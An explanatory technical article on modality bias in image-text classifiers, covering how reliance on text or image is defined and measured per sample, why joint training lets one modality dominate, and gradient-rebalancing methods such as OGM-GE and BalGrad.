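# Modality bias in multimodal classifiers: measuring, sample by sample, whether a model relies on text or on image

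## What it means for a classifier to rely on text or on image

A multimodal classifier is a machine-learning model that takes two or more kinds of input, called modalities, and chooses one label from a fixed set. The most common pairing is an image with a text. In meme moderation, a typical use, the input is a picture with its caption, and the labels are "hateful" and "not hateful". Other classifiers sort news posts into real and fake. Such a model can score well while its output depends almost entirely on the text or almost entirely on the image. Researchers usually call this problem modality bias and have built a range of methods to detect it, some of which work on one input at a time.

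Memes make it easy to see what such a model misses. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the sentence "love the way you smell today". The sentence and a photograph of a skunk are each harmless, but the sentence printed over the photograph is an insult. Printed over a photograph of roses, it is a compliment. A moderator who saw only the words or only the picture could not tell which meme was insulting.

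*On Modality Bias Recognition and Reduction* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2022) divides a typical classifier into three stages. First, encoders, usually one neural network per modality, turn the image and the text into lists of numbers. Fusion then combines the two modalities. The simplest version averages the scores of an image model and a text model, while another joins the two lists end to end and trains a small network on the result. The final stage produces a logit for each label, a raw score that a standard formula converts into a probability, and the classifier picks the label with the highest logit. A vision-language model (VLM), a large model that accepts both images and text and is usually built on a language model, can also classify by choosing among given answers.

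Developers train the model on one set of labelled examples and measure its accuracy on a held-out test set. The two sets usually come from the same source, so an accidental pattern in one tends to recur in the other. To measure how well the label can be predicted from one modality alone, researchers run a unimodal baseline, which is a separate model, or the same model, given only the image or only the text.

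Modality reliance is a neutral term for how much a model's output on a given input depends on one modality. A model has modality bias when it relies on one modality more than the task warrants. The literature uses both terms much more loosely.

### Four things that go by the name of modality bias

A dataset has modality bias when one modality alone is enough to predict its labels. *Text Takes Over* (2025) examines datasets for detecting a speaker's intent, on which Mistral-7B, a language model that received only the text, did better than the multimodal competitors. Text alone was enough to classify 50–70% of the samples correctly, and over 90% needed the text, either by itself or in combination with other modalities. Only the 50–70% figure is a sign of bias in the dataset, because a sample can need its text without being text-biased, as the skunk meme does.

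The term can also describe a model. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines modality bias as a model's tendency to decide from a single modality. Guo and colleagues trace this tendency to a spurious link between that modality and the labels. In their example, every 0 in a set of coloured digits is blue, so a network can learn to answer "0" to anything blue without ever learning the shape. They count colour and shape as separate modalities, which is broader than the word's usual meaning. A cue like the blue colour is a unimodal shortcut, meaning a cue in one modality that predicts the label in the data without the reasoning the task is supposed to test.

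Modality bias can also develop during training. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias*, write that it arises when some modalities "dominate the learning process" and others contribute less. This results in a weak encoder, which extracts less from its modality than it could have. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, list the names earlier researchers gave this problem, including model laziness, modality competition and modality greediness.

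Finally, a large model may answer from what it already knows. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLM that receives a picture of a drone with eight propellers and answers that there are four. The model may have miscounted, been misled by a false statement in the accompanying text, or relied on what it learnt before, since most drones do have four propellers. Lu and colleagues use the term "language prior" only for this last case, and they check for it by asking the question without the image or the accompanying text. Older work on visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures, uses the term more loosely. Guo and colleagues apply it to models that learn from the training set that the answer to "how many" questions is usually 2, which is a shortcut like the blue-digit one.

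Papers often mix up these senses of modality bias. Zheng and colleagues define it through the learning process, but their evidence for it is outputs that follow the language model's prior knowledge. Lin and colleagues set out to find bias in benchmarks but define it as a tendency of models. The confusion matters in practice because the remedies differ. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark for VLMs, separates two reasons why a model can answer a question about an image without the image. In some questions, the wording or the answer options leave only one plausible choice, and a better question would fix that. Others ask for a fact that the language model already learned in training, so the number of such questions in a benchmark depends on the model being tested.

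The four can also occur separately. A dataset may leak its labels through the text while a model trained on other data does not use the leak. A model with a strong prior can fail on a dataset in which neither modality leaks the label. A weak image encoder does little visible harm when the captions are enough to predict the label.

### When relying on one modality is right

A slur in a caption makes a meme hateful whatever the picture shows. Kiela and colleagues removed memes with slurs from their collection for this reason, calling them "unimodal by definition". Among the remaining memes that were hateful through one modality alone, almost all were hateful through the text. A classifier that judges these memes by their captions does what a careful moderator would do. Madaan and colleagues make a similar distinction in sentiment analysis. Strongly positive words in a transcript can be enough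 to determine the sentiment, whereas detecting sarcasm requires comparing the words with the voice or the face.

The share of a prediction attributed to each modality doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the right evidence. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that predicts a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, from a chest X-ray and a written report. The paper's measure attributes 86.8% of the prediction to the image, 12% to the text and 1.2% to their interaction. The high image share is not a problem in itself, since an X-ray is where one would look for a collapsed lung, but the prediction depends on a tube visible in the image, and the report rules the diagnosis out. When Hasić and colleagues edit out the region around the tube, the prediction changes to a different condition.

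Relying on one modality is legitimate when that modality is enough to determine the answer, for a reason that will still apply to new data. It is a fault when the cue is an accident of the dataset, or when the model ignores evidence in the other modality that should change the answer. Editing the input can test for the second fault. Replacing the picture under a slur should not change the output, but replacing a skunk with roses under "love the way you smell today" should change it from hateful to harmless. Kiela and colleagues included harmless variants of this kind, which they call benign confounders, in their dataset.

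Equal use of both modalities is therefore a poor target, although some definitions imply it. Zheng and colleagues define bias as the contribution of the dominant modality divided by that of the underused one, so a high ratio means strong bias. They offer the ratio as an illustration, not for calculation. Under this definition, a correct decision about a slur would count as maximally biased. *Beyond Forced Modality Balance* (2026) proposes, more sensibly, that balance is meaningful only where the modalities carry comparable amounts of information about the task.

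Experiments in *BalanceBenchmark* (2025) support this. The survey tuned a range of balancing methods and recorded accuracy at each degree of imbalance. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate degree, and pushing the modalities as close to equality as the methods allowed lowered it, in some cases below the baseline. Balancing is difficult partly because the signals available during training are ambiguous. According to *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a modality can reach a low training error because it carries strong evidence, because the network has memorised the examples, or because it contains a shortcut. A method that holds back whichever modality fits fastest may therefore suppress the useful one.

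Hasić and colleagues compare the reliance behind each prediction with the model's usual pattern instead of the balance standard, and send unusual predictions to a human for review. This works if the shortcut is rare. A shortcut that affects a large share of the data becomes part of the usual pattern, and they concede that it may then pass as typical.

### Six cases

Each sample has three predictions to compare, made from the image alone, the text alone, and both together. Six combinations of correct and incorrect predictions cover most of the important cases.

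| Case | Image alone | Text alone | Both together | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right | A slur over a neutral photograph |
| B | right | wrong | right | An absurdly doctored picture with an ordinary caption |
| C | right | right | right | An absurdly doctored picture with an impossible headline |
| D | wrong | wrong | right | The skunk with "love the way you smell today" |
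| E | right | wrong | wrong | A doctored picture whose plausible caption decides the output |
| F | wrong | wrong | wrong | A seamless fake with a plausible caption |

Two combinations are missing. One is E with the modalities swapped, where the text alone is right and the joint prediction is wrong. In the other, each modality alone is right but the joint prediction is wrong, which would point to a defect in the fusion.

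With two labels, the joint prediction matches the text-only prediction in both cases A and E, so the model may rely on the text to the same degree in both. The joint prediction is correct in A but wrong in E, even though the image-only prediction in E is correct. A method that measures reliance could reasonably give both samples the same score, but a method that rewards correct predictions could not.

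The first four cases correspond loosely to terms from information theory. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng et al., 2023) divides the information that two modalities give about a label into redundancy (present in both), uniqueness (present in only one) and synergy (emerging only from the combination). *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives examples of each. A smile is redundant when someone is telling an obviously funny joke, and medical sensors that each measure something different supply unique information. Sarcasm, where the words and the manner disagree, shows synergy.

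*MMoE* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) applies the terms redundant, unique and synergistic to single samples. It counts how many of the image-only and text-only predictions differ from the multimodal prediction. The sample is redundant if neither differs (case C), unique if one differs (A or B), and synergistic if both differ (D).

The rule's result depends on what counts as "the multimodal answer". Their formal definition uses the prediction of a multimodal model, but they allow the human label to replace it when sorting training data. The choice makes no difference in cases A to D, because the joint prediction is correct. In case E, with two labels, the unique information is in the image by the human label and in the text by the model's prediction. Case F is synergy by the human label but redundancy by the model's prediction, since all three predictions agree on the same wrong answer. Using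 the human label therefore classifies a sample as synergistic even when it is merely too hard for the unimodal models. They found that ALBEF, a vision-language model from 2021, detects sarcasm with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 89% on redundant samples and about 24% on synergistic ones, but some of that gap probably reflects ordinary difficulty.

Lucky guesses also make the cases harder to tell apart. Suppose a dataset has two labels, neither modality alone carries any information about them, and the joint model is always right. Every sample is then a D. But if the two unimodal models guess independently, each is right half the time, and about a quarter of the samples end up in each of A, B, C and D. One correct answer from a unimodal model is therefore weak evidence that its modality contains the answer. The test in *MMGist* sensibly guards against this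 by sampling eight text-only answers for every question and recording the share that are correct.

### Samples, models and averages

The modality that drives a classifier's output is a property of the model, and it can differ from the modality that holds the answer, which is a property of the sample. The same skunk meme is a D for a good multimodal classifier and an F for one that has never learnt to combine pictures with words. Liang and colleagues measure the two properties separately by running the same calculation once with the dataset's labels and once with a model's predictions in their place.

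In practice the separation is hard to maintain, because most methods have to use some model to find out what a sample contains. Madaan and colleagues say that the dependencies they measure are a function of both the data and the model. They take a majority vote among three VLMs of different sizes, hoping that individual quirks will cancel out. These quirks can be large. *Tri-PvP* (2026) tested models on images, audio and text that contradicted one another, and found that Qwen2.5's answers consistently leaned towards whichever modality came last before the question. Reordering the same content therefore changed the model's apparent bias.

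Averaging over a dataset can also hide differences between samples. *Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2023) compares two video clips labelled "motorcycling". The motorcycle is hard to make out in one clip, while its wheel is in plain view in the other, so the sound may matter more for the first clip and the picture for the second. An average over the two could suggest that the model relies equally on both modalities, which would be true of neither clip.

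Lin and colleagues sort samples into three types: uni-image, where the image dominates; uni-text, where the text dominates; and modality-balanced, where neither does. Three annotators judged 300 posts from each of two misinformation datasets. In Fakeddit, which consists of Reddit posts, they labelled 15% as uni-image, 75% as modality-balanced and 10% as uni-text. In MMFakeBench, which is synthetic, the figures were 13%, 74% and 13%. If each uni-image post scores +1, each uni-text post −1 and the rest 0, the average is 0.05 for Fakeddit and 0 for MMFakeBench. Both averages are close to zero even though about one post in four leans clearly to one side. A per-sample score is meant to keep the detail that averaging loses.

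The label "modality-balanced" covers two different cases. Lin and colleagues asked their annotators how far both modalities together allow a prediction that neither would allow alone, which describes the skunk meme, case D. Their automatic measures assign the same label whenever neither modality outweighs the other, which also includes case C, where either modality would have been enough. Someone answering the annotation questions would rate a C sample high for the image, high for the text and low for the combination, and none of the three labels fits that pattern.

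## How training makes one modality dominate

An encoder can end up weak even when its modality contains useful evidence. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. In most multimodal classifiers, a single loss trains both encoders. Once the model predicts the training labels well from the text, little error remains for the image encoder to learn from.

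### One error signal for two encoders

In an additive classifier, the image side produces a logit v(c) for each label c, the text side produces a logit t(c), and the classifier's logit is their sum, z(c) = v(c) + t(c). This form also covers the common design that concatenates the two encoders' outputs and applies one linear layer. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) splits that layer's weights into one block per modality, which makes the output a sum of two contributions plus a constant.

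The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p(c) = exp z(c) / Σₖ exp z(k)

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label y:

L = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σₖ exp z(k)

To see how the loss responds to one logit, differentiate with respect to z(c). The term −z(y) contributes −1 if c is the right label and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the sum contributes exp z(c) / Σₖ exp z(k), which is p(c). Writing 1[c = y] for a number that is 1 when c is the right label and 0 otherwise,

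∂L/∂z(c) = p(c) − 1[c = y]

Because z(c) is a plain sum, a small change in v(c) has the same effect on the loss as an equal change in t(c). The derivative is therefore the same for both modalities. Each encoder's gradient, which sets the direction and size of its update, multiplies this error by how strongly the encoder's own weights affect its logits:

image gradient = Σ꜀ (p(c) − 1[c = y]) × ∂v(c)/∂(image weights)

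text gradient = Σ꜀ (p(c) − 1[c = y]) × ∂t(c)/∂(text weights)

With two labels, the error depends only on the margin m, the right label's logit minus the other's. The probability of the right label is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the size of the error is 1 minus that probability. Before training, both modalities contribute a margin near 0, so the probability is about 0.5 and both encoders receive an error of about 0.5. Suppose the text encoder then reaches a margin of 3 while the image encoder still contributes nothing. The probability rises to about 0.95 and the error falls to about 0.05. The image encoder now receives about a tenth of its original error, although it has learnt nothing yet. If it were trained alone on the same images, it would still receive an error of about 0.5.

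The training signal shrinks separately for each sample. If the text gives a margin of 3 on 90 of 100 training memes and a margin of 0 on the other 10, the total error drops from 50 to about 9, and more than half of what remains comes from those 10. The image encoder then trains mainly on memes that the captions don't settle, which could be useful. But a large text encoder can also memorise those 10 captions, which removes the remaining signal.

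Peng and colleagues trained a joint audio-visual model on VGGSound, a collection of video clips labelled by the sounds in them, then froze each encoder and fitted a new classifier to its output. Both encoders did worse than encoders trained on one modality alone, and the visual encoder lost more. The joint model still had the best overall accuracy, so a good multimodal score does not guarantee that each encoder is strong.

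### Which modality gets ahead

The derivation does not determine which modality dominates or whether the other ever catches up. Four theoretical accounts published between 2019 and 2024 address these questions.

A joint network could always match the best unimodal one by setting the other modalities' weights to zero, but Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) found that adding modalities can lower accuracy. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, they tested networks on Kinetics, a video dataset of 400 human actions. A network given only the frames reached 72.6% accuracy. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and optical flow (a record of motion between frames) lowered it to 70.0%. They blamed overfitting, which means learning patterns that hold in the training set but not in new data, because joint networks generally had higher training accuracy and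 lower validation accuracy than unimodal ones.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that modalities overfit at different rates, so one training schedule can't suit them all. They measure this with the overfitting-to-generalisation ratio, O/G, where O is the growth in the gap between validation and training loss over a stretch of training and G is the fall in validation loss. To correct the imbalance, their method, Gradient-Blending, gives each modality its own classifier and loss alongside the joint one, and weights each loss by G/O². If the frames have G = 0.2 and O = 0.1 while the sound has G = 0.1 and O = 0.2, the frames get eight times the weight. The best version reached 75.8% accuracy with frames and sound. The formula assumes that the modalities' overfitting is uncorrelated, which they checked only informally.

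Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that chance can also determine which modality dominates. In their simplified setting, each encoder is a single layer with random starting weights, and the classifier adds the two outputs. Each modality contains a feature for every label, but in a small fraction μ of samples that feature is too weak to identify the label. A network trained on one modality fits the training set perfectly and has a test error of about μ. A jointly trained network also fits the training set perfectly, but for each label it learns the feature from only one modality, which they call the winning modality.

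One modality comes to dominate because a feature's strength grows at a rate proportional to the square, or a higher power, of its current strength. Suppose two features start at 0.10 and 0.11 and each grows at a rate equal to its own square. After nine units of time, the first has reached 1 and the second 11, so a 10% lead has become an elevenfold one. During training, the leading feature fits the examples and the shared error falls, so the other feature stays near its starting value.

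Errors then occur where the winning modality's feature is weak, so the joint test error is roughly an average of the two values of μ, weighted by how often each modality wins. If μ is 2% for text and 6% for images, and text wins 70% of the labels, the joint error is about 3.2%, worse than text alone. This does not always hold for real networks, since the joint model on VGGSound beat both unimodal ones. The prediction that dominance varies by label has better support. When Huang and colleagues classified products from pictures and text, an image-only network had some success on labels such as "fabric" and "business", while the jointly trained image encoder scored zero on them.

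In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed the greedy learner hypothesis that a network comes to rely on the modality it learns from fastest and then stops learning to use the others. Their networks have one branch per modality, with layers that pass information between the branches. To measure how much one branch relies on another, they replace the information passed from the other branch with its average over the training data and record the share of accuracy lost, which they call the conditional utilisation rate. In a hand-gesture task, the colour-video branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth information, whereas the depth branch lost 1% without colour video.

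As a control, Wu and colleagues fed the same modality into both branches. Across many training runs, the imbalance then leaned toward each branch equally often and averaged about zero. With two different modalities, the average imbalance was about 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 on the three datasets, so the modalities determine its usual direction. Each branch in these networks has its own loss, so a shared error signal can't fully explain the imbalance. A branch can also lower its own loss by using information from the other branch.

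The fourth account concerns deep linear networks, which stack layers with no nonlinear step between them. These networks can compute only weighted sums of their inputs, but theorists can analyse how they learn. During training they go through a unimodal phase, when they have learnt from one modality but not yet from the other. Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, credit Zhang and colleagues with showing that this phase depends on the network's depth and starting weights. The later the modalities meet in the network, the longer the phase lasts. If the network has more weights than it needs to fit the training set, a long phase can make the bias permanent, because the training error can reach zero before the second modality has contributed. *Modality Equilibrium Matters* (2025) cites this result and different overfitting rates as the two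 main explanations for modality bias, and adds that the bias is also common when developers fine-tune large multimodal language models.

Later work has mostly confirmed that joint training weakens an encoder, though the details differ. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) reports that models come to rely on a subset of their modalities under many fusion strategies. *AIM* (2025) found that joint training on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips whose actions can be both seen and heard, substantially weakened the visual encoder but left the dominant audio encoder about as good as one trained on audio alone. This differs from VGGSound, where joint training weakened both encoders. *Mitigating Sample-Level Imbalance via Probabilistic Separation for Adaptive Multimodal Fusion* (2025) combines two of the older ideas, describing a strong modality that overfits early while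 the weak one remains underfitted.

Whether one modality dominates can also depend on the encoders. In *See-Saw Modality Balance*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on MM-IMDb to predict a film's genres from its poster and plot description. With ViT for images and BERT for text, neither modality dominated. With the smaller ResNet-50 and DistilBERT, conventionally trained classifiers relied heavily on the text.

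### Rebalancing the gradients

The most direct remedy is to change the size of each encoder's updates. Peng and colleagues' method, OGM-GE, estimates how well each modality is doing from the probability that its part of the logits gives to the right label. It sums these probabilities over a batch and computes ρ, the ratio of the stronger modality's sum to the weaker one's. It then multiplies the stronger encoder's gradient by 1 − tanh(αρ), where α sets the strength of the intervention. If text is the stronger modality, with ρ = 3 and α = 0.1, the text encoder's gradient shrinks to about 71% of its original size. The text margin then grows more slowly, so the image encoder keeps a large error signal for longer.

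Slowing the stronger encoder makes training take longer, according to *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024). It also makes the gradients smaller, so they carry less of the random noise that often helps a network generalise, and OGM-GE adds noise back to compensate. *AIM* found that existing balancing methods generally improved the weak modality but made the dominant one worse. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by training on single modalities before joint training begins. Other methods resample the training data using per-sample scores.

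Speeding up the weaker encoder often fails, according to Vo and colleagues, because both encoders' gradients contain the same error. Once the stronger modality dominates that error, amplifying the weaker encoder's gradient only rescales a poor signal. Estimates of the imbalance taken from the joint loss are flawed for the same reason. Their method attaches a small linear classifier, called a probe, to each encoder's output and sends no gradient from the probe back to the encoder. The probe's accuracy measures how useful the encoder's output is, and the method multiplies the weaker encoder's gradient by up to 2.

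The result depended on the data. On CREMA-D, where models recognise emotions from actors' faces and voices, joint training reached about 61.6%, OGM-GE 69.1%, and the two methods together 71.5%. On two sentiment benchmarks where text alone is nearly sufficient, the combination only matched the strongest existing method. Independent probes also leave the gradient unchanged. In the binary example, doubling an error of 0.05 gives 0.1, still far below 0.5. Vo and colleagues include an optional image-only loss, whose error doesn't shrink when the text prediction is correct.

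### BalGrad step by step

Kwon and colleagues developed BalGrad for image and text classifiers. It adds a separate classifier to each modality and trains the two to predict the label and to agree with each other. It measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ.

If both modalities were trained equally strongly to agree, the better one's predictions would move towards the worse one's. BalGrad therefore weights each modality's agreement gradient by its share of the summed image and text losses. If the image loss is 0.6 and the text loss 0.2, the image's agreement gradient gets a weight of 0.75 and the text's gets 0.25, so agreement training moves the image's predictions more than the text's. A further factor, meant to let the modalities learn independently at first, rises from 0.75 to 1 during training.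 By the published formula, it passes 0.99 after five iterations, so any such effect is very brief.

BalGrad then compares the gradient of the main classification loss with the combined agreement gradient. If they conflict, a step to improve classification would increase the disagreement, so BalGrad removes the conflicting part of the classification gradient by projection. For example, if the agreement gradient is (1, 0) and the classification gradient is (−1, 2), their dot product is negative, and projection turns the classification gradient into (0, 2). If the two don't conflict, BalGrad leaves the classification gradient unchanged.

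Kwon and colleagues tested the method on Hateful Memes, MM-IMDb and UPMC Food-101, which pairs pictures of 101 kinds of food with recipe text. They trained on complete data, then blanked out one modality at a time during testing. The gap in the table is the difference between the scores in the two blanked conditions. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all labels.

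| Dataset and measure | Training | Image and text | Image blanked | Text blanked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101, accuracy (%) | Baseline | 76.0 | 13.0 | 63.5 | 50.5 |
| | BalGrad | 80.3 | 25.5 | 65.0 | 39.5 |
| Hateful Memes, AUROC (%) | Baseline | 65.1 | 64.3 | 55.6 | 8.7 |
| | BalGrad | 67.4 | 65.9 | 57.6 | 8.3 |
| MM-IMDb, macro F1 (%) | Baseline | 44.1 | 18.9 | 18.4 | 0.5 |
| | BalGrad | 43.2 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 1.3 |

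BalGrad clearly succeeded on Food-101, where the text became much more useful and overall accuracy rose by more than four points. On Hateful Memes the gap between modalities barely moved, and with only 500 test memes a change of 0.4 points is well within chance. Other rebalancing methods got no benefit from the images there. OGM-GE, for example, scored 66.8% with the images blanked and 66.7% with them present. On MM-IMDb, where neither modality dominated before rebalancing, BalGrad slightly lowered the overall score and widened the gap, though OGM-GE widened it far more, to 12.2 points.

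Kwon and colleagues froze both encoders in the main tests and trained only the layers above them, so the experiments provide limited evidence about weak encoders. The imbalance still arose, so it doesn't require one encoder to hinder the other's training. In their ablation, they tested reweighting alone, projection alone, and both together, but not the separate losses alone, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from those simpler additions.

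### What rebalancing cannot fix

Even with better encoders, a classifier may not combine their evidence. Suppose the skunk and roses memes also appear with a second caption, "you smell nothing like this", which makes the skunk a compliment and the roses an insult. A classifier that adds text and image logits can't get all four memes right. The two insults together contain each picture and each caption once, and so do the two compliments, so both pairs have the same total margin towards "hateful". That total would have to be positive for the insults and negative for the compliments. *MSCR* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from balance and adds a training term that rewards joint predictions for improving on the combined unimodal ones.

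Rebalancing during training also doesn't determine how much weight the finished classifier gives each modality on a new input. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* that gradient methods address undertrained encoders but don't correct how much the model depends on a modality when it makes predictions.

Rebalancing the modalities during training works worst when only one of them predicts the label. If captions determine every label in the training set and the pictures carry no information about the label, the image encoder can lower its loss only by memorising pictures, and slowing the text encoder would encourage this. Rebalancing can help a great deal when the pictures do carry the answer. Wu and colleagues paired grey digits with coloured copies whose colours predicted the label in training but barely did so in validation. Ordinary joint training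 reached 45.3% accuracy, and giving extra training steps to the slower modality raised this to 91.0%. A network that saw only the grey digits reached 99.1%.

The error p(c) − 1[c = y] depends only on the predicted probability and the label, so a text margin of 3 shrinks the image encoder's signal equally whether the margin comes from a slur or from an accident of data collection. Adding benign confounders to the data can keep the signal from shrinking, because the same caption then appears with both labels. Until the image encoder contributes, any text margin that lowers the error on one meme of such a pair raises it equally on the other, so the average size of the error over the pair stays at exactly 0.5.

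## Removing or swapping one modality

To test whether a trained classifier relies on the picture in a meme, one can change the picture, keep the caption, and compare the two outputs. This is more reliable than comparing the classifier with a separately trained unimodal baseline, because the model stays fixed. As Sim, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (2025), adding images to a language model also adds trainable parameters, which can raise accuracy even if the images are irrelevant to the task. The difficult parts are choosing what to replace the picture with and deciding how to compare the outputs.

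### The perceptual score

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, measured reliance by the accuracy a model loses. For one sample with the right label y, the score of the image is

image score = 1[f(image, text) = y] − average over j of 1[f(imageⱼ, text) = y]

f is the classifier, and 1[...] is again 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Imageⱼ comes from sample j, drawn at random from the test set, so the second term is the expected accuracy under permutation. The text score keeps the image and permutes the text. Gat and colleagues approximated the expected accuracy with five draws. If a classifier correctly labels the skunk meme "hateful" and gives the same label with two of five random pictures, the image score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A negative score means the model does better with other pictures than with the right one.

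The dataset score is the average of the per-sample scores. LXMERT, an early vision-language model, answered 69.0% of the questions correctly in VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, and 36.5% after the images were shuffled, so its average image score was 32.5 points. Gat and colleagues then divide this average by one of two numbers. Task normalisation uses the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, here 100 − 31.4 = 68.6. Model normalisation uses the model's own accuracy, 69.0. Both give LXMERT a normalised image score of about 47%.

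The choice of normalisation can reverse a ranking. LMH, a method that reduces reliance on the wording of questions, had an accuracy of 54.3% and an image score of 26.4 points. Its normalised image score was well below LXMERT's under task normalisation (39%) but slightly above it under model normalisation (49%). Task normalisation mixes reliance with ability, since a weak model has little accuracy to lose. Neither normalisation affects comparisons between samples for the same model, because each divides all of that model's scores by a single number.

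Gat and colleagues also tested the score on synthetic data in which the label depended on whether two hidden numbers, one in each of two inputs, had the same sign. A small neural network classified these data perfectly, and permuting either input lowered its accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to chance. A logistic regression, which cannot multiply its inputs, stayed at chance with or without permutation, so its scores were near zero. With two equally common labels, a modality essential to the model therefore gets an average score of about 0.5 rather than 1.

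The paper became known for claiming that more accurate question-answering models use the image less. Its evidence comes mainly from VQA-CP, a benchmark rearranged so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test data. There, three models with accuracies of 52.2%, 54.2% and 57.9% had image scores of 25.1, 24.3 and 21.4 points. The most accurate, CSS, got 83.1% of yes-or-no questions right with the correct image and 82.5% with a random one. CSS trains on extra, altered samples, which change how often each answer occurs. Questions beginning with "has" never had the answer "yes" in the original training data but usually did in the test data, and CSS answered "yes" to all of them. When Gat and colleagues gave LMH the same balance of answers without altering any image or question, its accuracy rose to 57.5%, almost as high as CSS's.

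On VQAv2, the image score rose with accuracy across all four models, and LXMERT scored highest on both. The abstract describes this trend as consistent across four datasets, but the scores don't support that.

### Scoring the six cases

Permutation takes several runs per sample. Plain removal needs only the three predictions from the earlier table of cases, provided they all come from the same classifier. Each prediction counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The image score is the joint result minus the text-only result, and the text score is the joint result minus the image-only result.

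| Case | Example | Image score | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A slur over a neutral photograph | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| B | A doctored picture with an ordinary caption | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| C | A doctored picture with an impossible headline | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| D | The skunk with "love the way you smell today" | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| E | A doctored picture whose plausible caption decides the output | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
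| F | A seamless fake with a plausible caption | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The scores clearly separate C from D, but C and F both score (0, 0), because accuracy also stays constant when the model is always wrong. Treating (0, 0) as "modality-balanced" would group a sample that the model classifies correctly from either modality alone with one that it always gets wrong.

A pair of zeros does not show that the model ignored both inputs, either. In C, the model may have used both, but when one modality is removed, the other is still enough to produce the answer.

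The text scores of A and E differ only in sign, which shows that the text did harm in E. Taking the absolute value would remove that difference but would not help with F.

### What to put in place of the missing input

Every replacement changes the input in some way besides taking information out. For the skunk photograph, the main options are these:

| Replacement | What it does to the input |
|---|---|
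| No image | Turns the sample into a text-only input, which the model may not have met in training |
| Black, all-zero or noise image | Keeps the format, but looks unlike the training images |
| Blurred copy | Looks more natural, but keeps some colour and layout |
| Picture from a random meme | Uses a real picture and a real caption, but in a pairing that may never occur |
| Picture from another hateful meme (in-class) | Keeps the link between picture and label, but breaks the fit with this caption |
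| Picture from a harmless meme (out-class) | Makes any evidence in the picture point to the other label |

Practical limits often determine which replacement is used. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses a black image as its "no image" condition because some models do not accept an input without one. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared blurred, all-zero and noise images as replacements and found that blurring disturbed the input least. In the skunk example, though, blurring might not remove enough information, because a black-and-white animal on a lawn could still be visible.

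Removing the image can lower a VLM's accuracy even if the information in the image is kept. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested the VLM LLaVA-1.5 on questions about photographs, and it reached 88.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72.3% when a written description replaced the photograph, then rose to 84.4% when an image generator drew a new picture from that description. The new picture could hold no more information about the photograph than the description did, yet it recovered three quarters of the lost accuracy. A drop after removing the image can therefore come largely from the missing image format rather than from lost information.

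A VLM without an image does not behave like the language model inside it. On multiple-choice exams that involve no images, LLaVA scored 39.8%, while Vicuna, the language model it was built on, scored 53.9%. Adding generated images barely helped, so the gap probably has more to do with how training changed the model than with the missing image.

The content of the replacement image also affects the result. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models whether a chest X-ray showed a given finding, then replaced the X-ray and measured how many correct answers stayed correct. Qwen3-VL-32B kept 74% of its correct answers with another patient's X-ray that had the same label, and 64% with no image. With a noise image or a photograph of a cat it kept at most 41%, because it answered "No" every time. "No" is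 a reasonable answer to whether a cat photograph shows a collapsed lung, so that drop is partly an effect of the photograph itself and not only of losing the X-ray.

Another model, Gemma-4-26B, declined to answer most questions about the cat. Refusals should be analyzed separately from answers, as *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) shows for VLMs that choose actions from pictures of a road. One model's outputs were strongly associated with whether the frame was real or blank, but only because it gave 54 unreadable answers to 144 blank frames. Among its readable decisions, there was no association.

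Removing text raises the same problem. *ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) replaced chest X-rays with others and recorded how often MedGemma-27B, a medical vision-language model, changed its answer to one question per X-ray. The answer changed in 1.4% of cases when the model also had the radiology report, 10.3% when it had no report, and 8.2% when neutral prose of the same length replaced the report. Filler text may therefore weaken the effect of the image slightly, but far less than a real report does.

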